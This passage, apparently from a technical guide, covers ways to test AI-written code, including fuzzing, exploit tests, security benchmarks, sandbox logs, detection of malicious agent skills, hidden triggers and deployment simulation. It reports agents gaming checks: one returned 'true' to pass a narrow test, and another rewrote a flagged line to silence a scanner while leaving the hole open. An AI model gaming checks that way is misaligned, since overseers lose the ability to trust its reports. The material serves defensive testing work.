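@given(lists(integers(1, 1000)), integers(1, 1000))
def test_refund(sales, refund):
    invoice = [("sale", s) for s in sales]
    before = total(invoice)
    after = total(invoice + [("refund", refund)])
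    assert after == before - refund
```

The first line makes Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, generate a list of sales and one refund. By default, it tries 100 sets of values. Fault A makes the total go up, so the test fails immediately. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input, meaning it looks for a simpler one that still fails. It would probably arrive at an invoice with no sales and a refund of 1, for which the importer returns 1 instead of −1.

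That example might be a false alarm if the company forbids refund-only invoices, because a correct importer could reject it. The generator would then have to include enough sales to cover the refund. The rule can also be too weak. If the importer added 10 to every total, both totals would be 10 too high and the test would still pass.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary tests that use chosen examples. A Claude model wrote both kinds of test for 16 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises whose reference solutions are sometimes wrong. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13.

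One solution, which calculates Fibonacci numbers, became extremely slow for large inputs. The example tests only tried numbers up to 35, while the property-based test went up to 100 and exceeded the 15-second limit. That test checked only that the result was not negative, so it revealed the fault only by timing out.

Other faults needed a carefully chosen example to expose them. One solution gave the wrong answer for zero and negative numbers, but the generator produced only numbers from 1 upwards. Another failed on text ending in two spaces, which the generator never produced.

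The study covers 16 problems, too few to show which kind of test is better overall. The researchers also removed 7 of the 146 property-based tests and 48 of the 468 example tests before counting, because those tests were wrong. A team checking a new change would have to identify the wrong tests itself.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues tried the method on much larger programs in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026). The ten widely used programs included the PostgreSQL database, the PyTorch machine learning library, the OpenSSH remote login program, and the GCC and Clang compilers. An agent running Claude Opus 5 read the code and documentation for one feature at a time, wrote properties and generators, ran the tests, and revised the tests whose failures it judged to be false alarms.

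The researchers sent maintainers 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected three and had yet to decide on 68. Other people had also reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The remaining 65 were new and were spread across all ten programs.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which an ordinary fuzzer would have missed. One of these was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, one setting should run a job every second day starting from Sunday, which means Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared its results with cronie's output, which wrongly included midnight on Monday.

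The low rejection rate came after an agent had discarded false alarms and the researchers had read and reproduced the remaining candidates themselves. In a separate part of the study, they examined 30 test failures and judged only nine to be genuine. A team that sent every failed property-based test straight to its engineers would probably interrupt them with false alarms most of the time.

Naziri and colleagues also compared the property-based tests with two fuzzers built for compilers, MetaMut and GrayC. Over 12 hours on each compiler, MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, GrayC found four, and the property-based tests found four. None of the property-based tests' crashes matched one from either fuzzer, which is a good reason to use both methods. The comparison favours the fuzzers, because they looked for crashes anywhere in the compiler, while the property-based tests covered 30 features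 of each compiler and checked mainly for wrong results.

The ten programs are established software, not AI-written code, so the study doesn't show how many faults property-based tests would find in an agent's changes. New code may well contain more obvious faults than a compiler tested for decades. It may also have less documentation, which could be a serious handicap because the documentation supplied the rule for 78% of the tests.

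### How a fuzzer finds Fault B

Fault B is a good target for fuzzing because detecting it takes only a time limit and no rule about invoices. Suppose the fuzzer starts with a 40-line sample invoice that has a company name in quotation marks on its first line, and a random change deletes the closing mark. The importer then runs the code that goes back to the opening mark, and the fuzzer saves the file because the file reached new code.

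It doesn't report a failure yet. With 40 lines, the importer reads at most 40 × 41 ÷ 2 = 820 lines in total, which takes less than a thousandth of a second. As with FFmpeg, the faulty code has run without visible harm. The file has to become much longer before the fault causes a failure.

A line break is a single character, so a fuzzer can make a file with about as many lines as characters, consisting of one quotation mark and almost nothing but line breaks. We assume that a nearly empty line takes as long to read as an ordinary one and, as before, that 1,000 lines take 0.1 seconds with Fault B.

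| File size | Line readings with Fault B | Time with Fault B | Time if each line is read once |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1,000 characters | 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 = 500,500 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| 100,000 characters | 100,000 × 100,001 ÷ 2 = 5,000,050,000 | 999 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds |

The larger file is 100 times as long as the smaller one, but the importer takes almost 10,000 times as long to read it. With a one-second limit, the test would pass on the smaller file and fail on the larger one. A correct importer would easily meet that limit, since it needs only a fiftieth of a second to read the larger file.

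The tester still has to let the fuzzer produce long enough files. With a one-second limit, Fault B first shows at about 1,000 × √(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 3,160 lines, so a fuzzer restricted to 1,000 characters would never find it. Even a file of 100,000 characters would be too short if each line has 50 characters, because its 2,000 lines take only about 0.4 seconds. The tester should therefore base the limits on the largest invoice the company expects. The starting inputs should also include some long files, because repeating the same code may not count as new coverage and the fuzzer might never make a long enough file without them.

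When a run exceeds the limit, the fuzzer saves the file that caused it. The tester can shorten the file until it only just fails. This leaves a quotation mark followed by some 3,160 line breaks, which makes the cause fairly obvious. After the agent repairs the importer, the team can keep the original 100,000-character file as a permanent test with the same one-second limit.

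## Checking for security holes and malicious behaviour

A fuzzer can find Fault B because a file that takes 17 minutes to read is an obvious failure. Many security holes cause no crash or delay. The program runs normally but gives access to someone who shouldn't have it, such as a stranger who can then read a customer's invoices. The most direct way to look for such a hole is to try the attack. Malicious code is harder to find because its author may have written it to do nothing during tests.

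### Tests that carry out an attack

An exploit is an input or a series of requests that takes advantage of a security hole. An exploit-based test runs one against the working program and checks whether it had the harmful effect. Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log without logging in, and the log could contain sensitive data. An exploit-based test could check for this hole in two lines.

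```
response = get("/api/error_log")    # no login
assert response.status == 401
```

A web server returns the code 401 when it refuses a request because the sender hasn't logged in. The insecure version sent the log instead, so it would fail this test.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests the security of complete server programs. It has 28 program descriptions, and a model writes each program in 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark runs each finished program in an isolated environment and sends it ordinary requests, then attacks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a test can check whether outsiders can read private files. The test plants a random string in a file that the program should keep private, sends a request that tries to reach the file, and looks for the string in the reply, which would show that the attack worked. Other tests inspect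 the program's files, database or memory use, because some attacks don't show in the reply.

A second way to get exploit-based tests is to take them from past repairs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. People had first written each feature insecurely and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. For security tests, they used the tests that the developers had added with their fix. To validate these, they checked that the insecure original passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both.

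One SusVibes task concerns the password-checking function in the web framework Django. The function must refuse logins to accounts that have no usable password. The secure version first does a fake password check, which takes about as long as a real one. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that refused immediately. It passed the functional tests because it gave the correct answer, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist.

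In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that many existing security tests only searched the source code for signs of the fix, so insecure code could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments. The researchers rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They then pasted the lines of each fix into the insecure version as comments and required that version to fail the new tests.

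All three benchmarks give credit for security only when the program also passes its functional tests, because a program that does nothing resists every attack.

### How much working code is also secure

The table shows the share of tasks in which the AI-written program worked, and the share in which it also resisted every attack. The September 2026 results come from Endor Labs, which sells security software and runs new models on the SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) report the two highest scores. The last row comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

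| Tasks | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SusVibes, original results from 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| BaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, a newer set in the same style | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | Six models | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
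| 48 tasks, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

On SusVibes, the best result has roughly tripled since 2025. Even so, 87.2% of Fable 5.1's programs worked but only 37.4% also passed the security tests, so about 57% of its working programs failed one. The old and new scores aren't exactly comparable, because Endor Labs left out tasks whose tests required details nobody could guess and gave no credit for fixes that the model appeared to remember from training. Counting those fixes would raise Fable 5.1's score to 41.3%. The post about GPT-6 Astra, published four days later, lists Fable 5.1 at 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of about one task.

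Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote secure, working programs for 60% of BaxBench but only 36% of the newer set. Most of these benchmarks also use tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones. Many ordinary changes never touch anything an attacker could use, so the top score of 25.1% on their benchmark doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary AI-written changes are insecure.

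A program that resists every attack in a benchmark may still be open to an attack that nobody tried. Von Arx and colleagues had a model write new exploits for the 28 BaxBench programs, and these flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure than the experts' exploits did. But the new exploits missed 164 insecure solutions that the experts' exploits had caught. Most of these stored passwords as plain text, which the new exploits didn't check for.

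A test can also fail to finish. In one BaxBench run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), some attacks didn't finish for 5 of the 28 programs. A team should record the result of an unfinished attack as unknown, because it is no evidence that the program is safe.

### Why working code can be easy to attack

Functional tests mostly check that a program accepts good input, while security often depends on refusing bad input. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes programs that reassemble data sent over a network in pieces. An attacker can send overlapping pieces, a case the task's written rules covered, but three programs by the model Kimi 2.6 only sorted the pieces and joined them. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks that gave a clear result succeeded.

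Fixing code until its tests pass can even make it less secure. Another model in the same study, MiniMax 2.5, wrote programs that handle web requests. Attacks on its programs succeeded 25% of the time when it worked without tests. When it could use test results to repair its code, its programs passed all the functional tests, but attacks succeeded 42% of the time.

Asking for secure code helps only slightly. On the 48 tasks in the table's last row, a general instruction to write secure code raised the share of programs that worked and were secure from 86.7% to 87.9%, but lowered the share that worked at all from 94.2% to 88.8%. Retrying didn't help much either. Without that instruction, six of the 48 tasks had no secure solution in any of five attempts. In the original SusVibes experiments, telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its score only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

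Wu and colleagues found that models almost never avoided a weakness when security depended on an unstated policy. Nobody can tell from the code whether a branch manager is allowed to see another branch's invoices, so someone has to write down that rule before an agent can follow it or a tester can try to break it.

### What attacks and scans each miss

A scanner can find dangerous code that an attack test never reaches. *SPLASH* (2026) gives the example of a program that runs text from a user as if it were code. If that line is in a rarely used part of the program, a scanner can flag it in seconds, while an attack test would need somebody to think of that part and write a request that reaches it.

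A missing security check often leaves no pattern for a scanner to match. If a program never checks whether a user may see a file, each line it does contain can look ordinary. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that an agent can sometimes silence a warning by rewriting the line while leaving the hole open. A test that attacks the rewritten program would still succeed.

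*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) measured how much two common scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, missed in 1,355 Python files. The scanners flagged 701 files and found nothing in the other 654. A language model then looked for weaknesses in the unflagged files, and wrote and ran an attack for each one it suspected. It fully or partly confirmed a weakness in 95 of these files (14.5%). Neither scanner warned about some common kinds of weakness, such as random numbers that an attacker could predict.

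The files came from collections about security weaknesses, so the 14.5% is not an estimate for ordinary code. The same model also suggested the weaknesses and judged the attacks, so a faulty attack program could have produced a false confirmation, much as a faulty fuzzing harness can make a correct library crash. The model may have missed other weaknesses.

*Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code each had a flaw that some input values would trigger. Several scanners together flagged only two of the 90, and both warnings were about a problem other than the proven flaw. The scanner CodeQL flagged none of the 90. These proofs cover short pieces of code, though, and in a complete program another check might block the dangerous values.

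Exploit-based tests raise fewer false alarms because they check for an actual effect. Von Arx and colleagues inspected all 71 exploits their system wrote for BaxBench and found only one unsound. Attacks that exhaust a program's time or memory were less reliable, because the descriptions rarely specified how much data a program must handle. The researchers left this type out of their main results.

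The company with the invoice importer would have the same difficulty with Fault B. A tester could send a 100,000-character file with a missing quotation mark, followed immediately by an ordinary invoice from another customer. The attack works if the second customer has to wait too long, so the company has to specify the largest file it accepts and the longest delay it will tolerate.

### Comparing the run record with the code's purpose

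Attack tests are designed for programs that are not malicious but may be attacked from outside. If the program itself may be malicious, the tester has to examine what it does when it is not under attack. The sandbox's record of a run helps with this, provided the tester knows what the program should do.

Before running the importer, the tester can list its expected behaviour. The list should come from the original request rather than the pull request description, because a malicious author could write a description that makes the harmful behaviour sound normal.

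| In the record | Expected from the importer | Needs an explanation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Connections | One request to the payment service | An attempt to reach any other address |
| Files read | Its own code, its packages and the invoice | A file of passwords or another program's keys |
| Files changed | The payment record in the output folder | A file that starts programs automatically |
| Processes | Python | A command shell or a download tool |

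The sandbox has to log a program's system calls to record which files the program reads. The tester can also leave a fake password file in the sandbox. The program has no reason to open this file, so opening it would be suspicious but would not expose any real passwords.

An unexpected entry may be harmless. For example, a package might check for updates or start another program to read the computer's settings. The tester needs to find out which code caused the entry and whether the importer needs that behaviour. But an attempt to send the customer's invoice to an unknown address would be very hard to explain innocently.

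### A study of malicious agent skills

Researchers have tested this kind of comparison on agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when it needs to do a particular task. A malicious skill might instruct the agent to upload passwords, or include a script that does so. In November 2026, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, presented a system that combines three kinds of analysis:

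1. The static analysis searches the skill's files for suspicious patterns, using 58,674 rules.
2. For the dynamic analysis, an agent tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The sandbox logs system calls, processes, network traffic and changed files. The agent skips dangerous actions and records what the skill told it to do.
3. In the agent-based analysis, a group of AI agents compares all this evidence with the skill's stated purpose and decides whether it is malicious.

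The system also checks where each piece of evidence came from. A log entry such as "I refused to upload the passwords" doesn't show that an upload happened, or even that the skill asked for one, because the agent running the skill might have misunderstood it. The evidence is much stronger if the system finds an instruction to upload them in the skill's own files.

Each suspicious behaviour in the sandbox gets a base score of 40, 70 or 100 for its severity. The system multiplies this by a number that reflects the quality of the evidence, such as 1.00 for an action that it observed directly and 0.85 for a dangerous instruction that it found in the skill but blocked. It then combines the results:

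score = min(100, highest result + 0.1 × sum of the other results + bonus)

The bonus is up to 15 points when independent pieces of evidence agree. A blocked instruction to upload passwords, for example, scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the system also observed a behaviour of medium severity, the score rises to 85 + 0.1 × 70 = 92 before any bonus. The score isn't a probability, and Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how much the results depend on these weights.

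The test set contained 80 malicious and 60 benign skills that were not used to develop the system. The table compares the system with existing scanners and with versions of it that had less evidence.

| Method | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 60 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
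| AI agents with the skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with static analysis | 28 | 3 |
| The same, with the sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| The full system | 68 | 5 |

The full system caught 85% of the malicious skills and raised false alarms on 8% of the benign ones. Most of the improvement came from the sandbox record, which raised the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 63 and cut false alarms from 21 to 5. With static analysis alone, the agents labelled far too few skills as malicious, but static analysis helped when they also had the sandbox record.

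The existing scanners did badly because benign skills also download packages and use passwords. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts for each benign skill and 60 for each malicious one, so a high alert count did not indicate a malicious skill. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less fair than it looks because that scanner used a much smaller language model.

An 8% false-alarm rate could still be a problem, because malicious skills are presumably much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose one skill in 100 is malicious and a company checks 10,000 of them. At the same rates, the system would catch 85 of the 100 malicious skills and raise 825 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

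The detection rate may be optimistic too. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from the MalSkillBench benchmark, which kept its generated samples only if they misbehaved in a sandbox. A sandbox is most likely to miss skills that stay harmless until some rare condition arises, so those skills would be less likely to get into such a collection.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a run without any malicious action does not prove a skill is benign. A single run may cover only part of what the skill can do, and another run might turn out differently because the agent chooses which actions to try. They mention logic bombs, which are harmful code that waits for a trigger. The same warning applies to the importer, whose first sandbox run looked clean.

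### Why hidden triggers are different

Tests tend to find ordinary faults in proportion to how often the conditions for them arise. If a fault has a chance *p* of appearing in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For example, suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains a refund. A tester who runs 5,000 typical invoices and checks the totals has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% chance of finding Fault A. If the tests miss an ordinary fault because it is very rare, it will probably be rare in production too, and few customers will be affected. (A rare fault can still be serious, of course, if each occurrence does a lot of damage.)

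This reasoning fails for Fault D, because somebody chose the trigger so that it would not arise in testing. Suppose customer numbers have eight digits, so there are 100 million of them, and one is the trigger. A million runs with random customer numbers have this chance of including it:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

The importer's first run took 0.4 seconds, so a million runs would take more than four and a half days on one machine. There would still be a 99% chance that the tester had never seen Fault D. The trigger is rare among random numbers, but in production the theft happens the first time the chosen customer sends an invoice.

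A company with many machines could try all 100 million customer numbers, but the tester doesn't know that the trigger is a customer number. It could just as well be a date, an amount or a combination of several things, and nobody could test all of those. Code may also behave differently when it detects a test.

The lines that send the invoice don't run for any other customer, so if they are in the importer's own code, a coverage tool will list them as untested. Spending an hour reading only those lines is much more useful than doing another million random runs, because the reviewer would find a network connection that has nothing to do with importing invoices.

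### The XZ Utils backdoor

A case from 2024 shows how a hidden trigger can get past the usual checks. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A human contributor spent about two years gaining trust within the project, then added a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a computer. AI had no part in it. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads the XZ library, so the backdoor could run inside that program.

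Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, discovered the XZ backdoor by accident. In his report to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he explained that remote logins on his Debian systems had been using a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the delay to the XZ library and found the hidden code.

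Reading the public source code would not have revealed the whole attack. Freund found that the attacker had disguised most of the harmful code as compressed test files. The script that activated it was in the project's release archives but not in the public repository. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda soon worked out that the backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key. Random login attempts would practically never have triggered it.

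Freund had earlier seen errors in routine tests with Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor had caused them, and the next release of XZ included changes to make them go away. Nobody recognised the errors as signs of an attack until the slow logins made Freund suspicious.

Freund discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, when it had mostly reached only test versions of Linux. The discovery was lucky, because a more efficient backdoor might have caused no noticeable delay. The case is still a good reason to record how long each run takes and to investigate unexplained changes in that time, even when every test passes. Fault D would be harder to notice this way, since for most customers it only compares one number with another.

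### Keeping the network block in production

The company can prevent the theft without finding Fault D. In the sandbox, the importer could connect only to a stand-in for the payment service. If the company keeps this rule in production and changes only the permitted address to that of the real service, the importer still can't contact anyone else.

Suppose the chosen customer sends an invoice two years after the release. Fault D detects the number and tries to send a copy to the unknown address. The network rule doesn't include that address, so the connection fails and the invoice stays inside the company. The rule works equally well whether the chance of seeing the trigger in testing was 1% or one in a billion, because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen it.

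The blocked connection is also the first clear evidence of the fault, so the company should record every blocked attempt and alert somebody. Otherwise, Fault D could remain in the importer indefinitely and take effect if an administrator later relaxed the rule.

For this to work, the rule has to be outside the importer, for example in a proxy that the importer can't change. The rule has to cover every package and every process that the importer starts, as well as DNS lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. If a later change needs a new address, someone other than the change's author should approve the address.

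Even if the company sets up the network block correctly, malicious code could still hide information in a payment request or try to pay the attacker. The company can reduce this risk by giving the importer a key that can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount. The block also doesn't prevent Fault C, because both copies of the payment request go to an address the importer is allowed to use.

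## Simulating the deployment

Fault C, the double payment, appears only when the payment service answers late, which neither the importer's code nor an invoice file can cause. To expose it, the tester has to simulate production conditions, including the other systems, traffic, delays and breakdowns.

The table lists six ways to simulate a deployment, roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic. The first four keep the change away from real customers. The last two touch production because they use live requests, and in a staged release real customers get the results.

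| Method | What goes in | What the tester compares | What it tends to miss |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Staging copy | Made-up or copied data | Results with the expected results | Odd data, heavy traffic, differences in settings |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Requests saved from production | The new version's output with the old version's | Situations that didn't arise during the recording |
| Simulated services | Test requests, plus answers and delays that the tester chooses | What the program sends with what it should send | Behaviour of the real service that the copy lacks |
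| Deterministic simulation | Generated requests and failures, all from one random seed | The state of the system with rules it must obey | Failures and rules that nobody built in |
| Running beside the live system | A copy of each live request | The new version's output with the live version's | Whatever the discarded output would have caused |
| Staged release | Live requests from a small share of users | Measurements for that share with the rest | Rare conditions, and problems that need full traffic |

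### Staging copies and recorded traffic

A staging copy is a second installation of the whole system, with its own servers and database. The tester installs the change there and uses the system as a customer would, for example by uploading an invoice through the website, then checks that a payment record appears in the database. This finds mistakes in how the parts fit together, such as a missing setting or a database column with a different name than the one in the code.

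Staging copies are usually smaller than production and get less traffic, and the made-up invoices used to test them tend to be tidy. Real customers send files with amounts in the wrong column, company names in three alphabets, and dates in the American order. Copying real invoices into staging brings in these oddities, but the company then has to protect private data from code that nobody has approved yet.

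With replay, the company saves real requests and later runs them through both the old and the new version. This is a differential test with inputs from customers, so it also includes their unusual requests. Replay can also expose Fault D, which random customer numbers were very unlikely to trigger. If the attacker chose an existing customer, and that customer sent an invoice during the recording, the replay will include the triggering number, and the sandbox's record will show the blocked connection. A more careful attacker could prevent this by adding a second condition, such as a date next year.

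Replay is much less useful against Fault C. The recording contains the payment service's old responses, which probably all arrived on time. And if the new importer sends a second payment request where the old one sent only one, the recording contains no response to the second. The tester can count the extra request as a difference, but needs a stand-in for the payment service to find out what would happen next.

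### A payment service that answers late

A simulated service imitates an outside system that the code depends on. The one in the importer's first run always answered immediately. The version below can also answer late, and it keeps a list of the payments it has made.

```
class PaymentService:
    def __init__(self, delays):
        self.delays = delays      # seconds before each answer
        self.payments = []

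    def pay(self, invoice, amount, wait):
        self.payments.append((invoice, amount))
        if self.delays.pop(0) > wait:
            raise TimeoutError
        return "paid"
```

Suppose the agent has already repaired Fault A, so the importer asks for the correct amount of 70, and it waits five seconds for an answer. This test makes the first answer take eight seconds and the second arrive immediately:

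```
service = PaymentService(delays=[8, 0])
import_invoice("invoice_1.csv", service)
assert service.payments == [("INV-1", 70)]
```

The service receives the first request and pays 70. After five seconds without an answer, the importer treats the request as lost and sends it again, so the service pays another 70. The list contains two payments, worth 140 in total, and the test fails. The test takes a fraction of a second because the simulated service reports the timeout without a real wait.

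Stopping the importer from sending any request twice would prevent duplicate payments, but an invoice would go unpaid if its only request was lost on the way. The tester therefore needs a second test in which the first request never reaches the service. In both tests, the service must pay each invoice exactly once. A better repair is for the importer to attach a unique reference to each payment and reuse it when it tries again, provided the payment service ignores any reference it has already received.

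### StrongDM's simulated services

Simulating one function of one service takes a few lines, but imitating a whole commercial product used to cost too much. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a three-person team at StrongDM, where McCarthy is chief technology officer, has agents do it. The team started in July 2025 with a rule that people must not write code, and a second rule says that people must not review it either. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes the product as security software that manages users' permissions across connected services. Willison writes that this is about the last thing he expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI-written code.

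At first the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that simply returned "true" to satisfy a narrow test. The team responded by writing scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do, from beginning to end. The team often stores these outside the codebase, where the agents can't see or rewrite them, so they serve as a kind of held-out test.

To run the scenarios, the team built simulated copies of Okta (which manages logins), Jira (which tracks tasks), Slack (a workplace chat service), Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, understood that the team had agents build each copy from the full public documentation of the service's API (the set of requests it accepts from other programs). The team also aimed to make each copy fully compatible with popular client libraries, which programmers use to connect to the real service.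 StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

The copies have no usage limits or fees, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. In one demonstration, simulated new employees introduced themselves in the simulated Slack and then asked for access to other simulated systems.

Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore replaced a simple pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

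satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

A language model can judge whether each run would satisfy the user, but the overall satisfaction rate can hide a rare, serious fault. Suppose that in five of 1,000 runs, the payment service responded late and the importer paid twice. If every other run went well, the satisfaction rate would be 99.5%. A team using this score would be wise to also set some strict rules, such as never paying twice, where a single violation blocks the release.

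All of this comes from the company, except for Willison's description of what the team showed invited guests. McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores and no figures for defects, outages or security incidents. The numbers in the account measure activity. For example, the company recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI model usage for each engineer, which Willison works out at about $20,000 a month. The account is good evidence that agents can build usable copies of large services and that a small team can work this way, but it doesn't show how reliable the resulting software is.

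The copies are also hardest to check in the situations where they are most useful. StrongDM values them partly because they can imitate failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service. For the same reason, the team can't compare a copy with the live service during those failures.

### Deterministic simulation

The test for Fault C worked because the tester already suspected late answers. A large system can fail through combinations of delays and breakdowns that nobody would think to try. Such a failure may be impossible to reproduce, because it depended on two messages arriving a thousandth of a second apart.

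Deterministic simulation deals with both problems. It generates the delays and failures at random, but in a way that allows the tester to repeat any run exactly. Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing* dates its practical use to around 2010, at Amazon's cloud business and at FoundationDB, the maker of a database that spreads its data over many machines. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* lists four sources of unpredictability that a simulator has to control: the order in which tasks run, random numbers, the clock, and communication with anything outside the simulation. The method goes like this:

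1. Put the whole system in one process that does one thing at a time. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes simulating an entire cluster of database machines this way. On real machines, tasks run side by side and the order can change from run to run.
2. Replace the clock, the network and the disks with simulated versions. A simulated clock can jump straight to the next event, so a one-hour wait takes no time. FoundationDB fits roughly ten hours of operation into one hour of simulation. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), about a database for financial transactions, reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.
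3. Choose a seed, which is a number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers, and the simulator uses them for every choice it makes.
4. Run the system on generated work while causing failures. TigerBeetle drops and reorders messages, cuts the network in two, and corrupts data on the simulated disk.
5. Check the rules that the system must always obey. One FoundationDB test arranges records in a ring and makes many changes that should each leave the ring whole. If two changes interfere with each other, the ring can break.
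6. If a rule fails, save the seed and the exact version of the code. Running that version again with that seed repeats the failure.

For the importer, the main loop might look like this:

```
for seed in 1, 2, 3, ...:
    random  = number generator started with seed
    clock   = simulated clock, set to zero
    service = simulated payment service, using random and clock
    run the importer on 20 generated invoices
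    if any invoice was not paid exactly once:
        report seed and code version
```

The simulator can also make rare problems common. If the real payment service answers late once in 1,000 requests, a tester would need 1,000 requests on average to see a late answer. The simulator can make half of all answers late, so the tester would need about two. FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night, and estimate the total so far at about a trillion hours of processor time. They adjusted that estimate upward to account for the high rate of failures in the simulations, so it isn't a measured running time.

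Some of the failures that FoundationDB simulates are elaborate. In one, which its engineers call swizzle-clogging, the simulator picks a random group of machines, stops their network connections one by one over a few seconds, then restores them in a different random order. Swizzle-clogging won an informal competition among the engineers to design the failure that found the toughest bugs.

Exact repetition makes the bugs much easier to repair. A member of the FoundationDB team, quoted by Willison (2024), explains that the team could rerun even the strangest failure as often as it liked and add more logging until it understood the cause. But the seed reliably reproduces the same events only with the same version of the code. A repaired program may use the random numbers in a different order, so the same seed can lead to different events. For Fault C, the team should therefore also keep the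 small test with the eight-second delay.

### The cost of control

Most existing software reads the real clock and uses the real network in hundreds of places. Antithesis says that making every part replaceable is generally impractical for a system already in production. The company sells an alternative, which runs ordinary software inside a virtual machine that behaves identically each time. Software tested this way still needs simulated versions of outside services. For the importer, that means a simulated payment service, and any mistake in it would affect every run.

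A team can also simulate only the most important part of a program. In *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST*, Wickström (2025) applied a lighter version of the method to a central component of Amp, a coding agent. Users had reported corrupted conversations and sessions that seemed to run forever, which were impractical, if not impossible, to reproduce by hand.

### Faults that simulators missed

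A simulator can find only the bugs that appear under the conditions it simulates. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes an example. At every step, the company's simulator had some chance of crashing a working machine and some chance of restarting a crashed one. This was a good way to check whether the database ever gave wrong results. But because crashed machines kept coming back, it was a poor test of whether the database could keep running when some never did. The company added a separate mode to test that.

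The generated work and the rules can also have gaps. TigerBeetle hired Jepsen, which specialises in finding faults in databases, to test its software. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) reports seven crashes, requests that the software repeated forever, and two cases of incorrect results. In one of these cases, a search with several conditions left out some of the matching records. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) says that most of Jepsen's findings were in places where the company expected weaknesses, but that the search code had appeared to be well fuzzed.

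Two incorrect results is a small number for a complicated database, and simulation is probably a large part of the reason. Still, an outsider using different tests found faults that an enormous number of simulated runs had missed.

### Simulating systems that agents wrote

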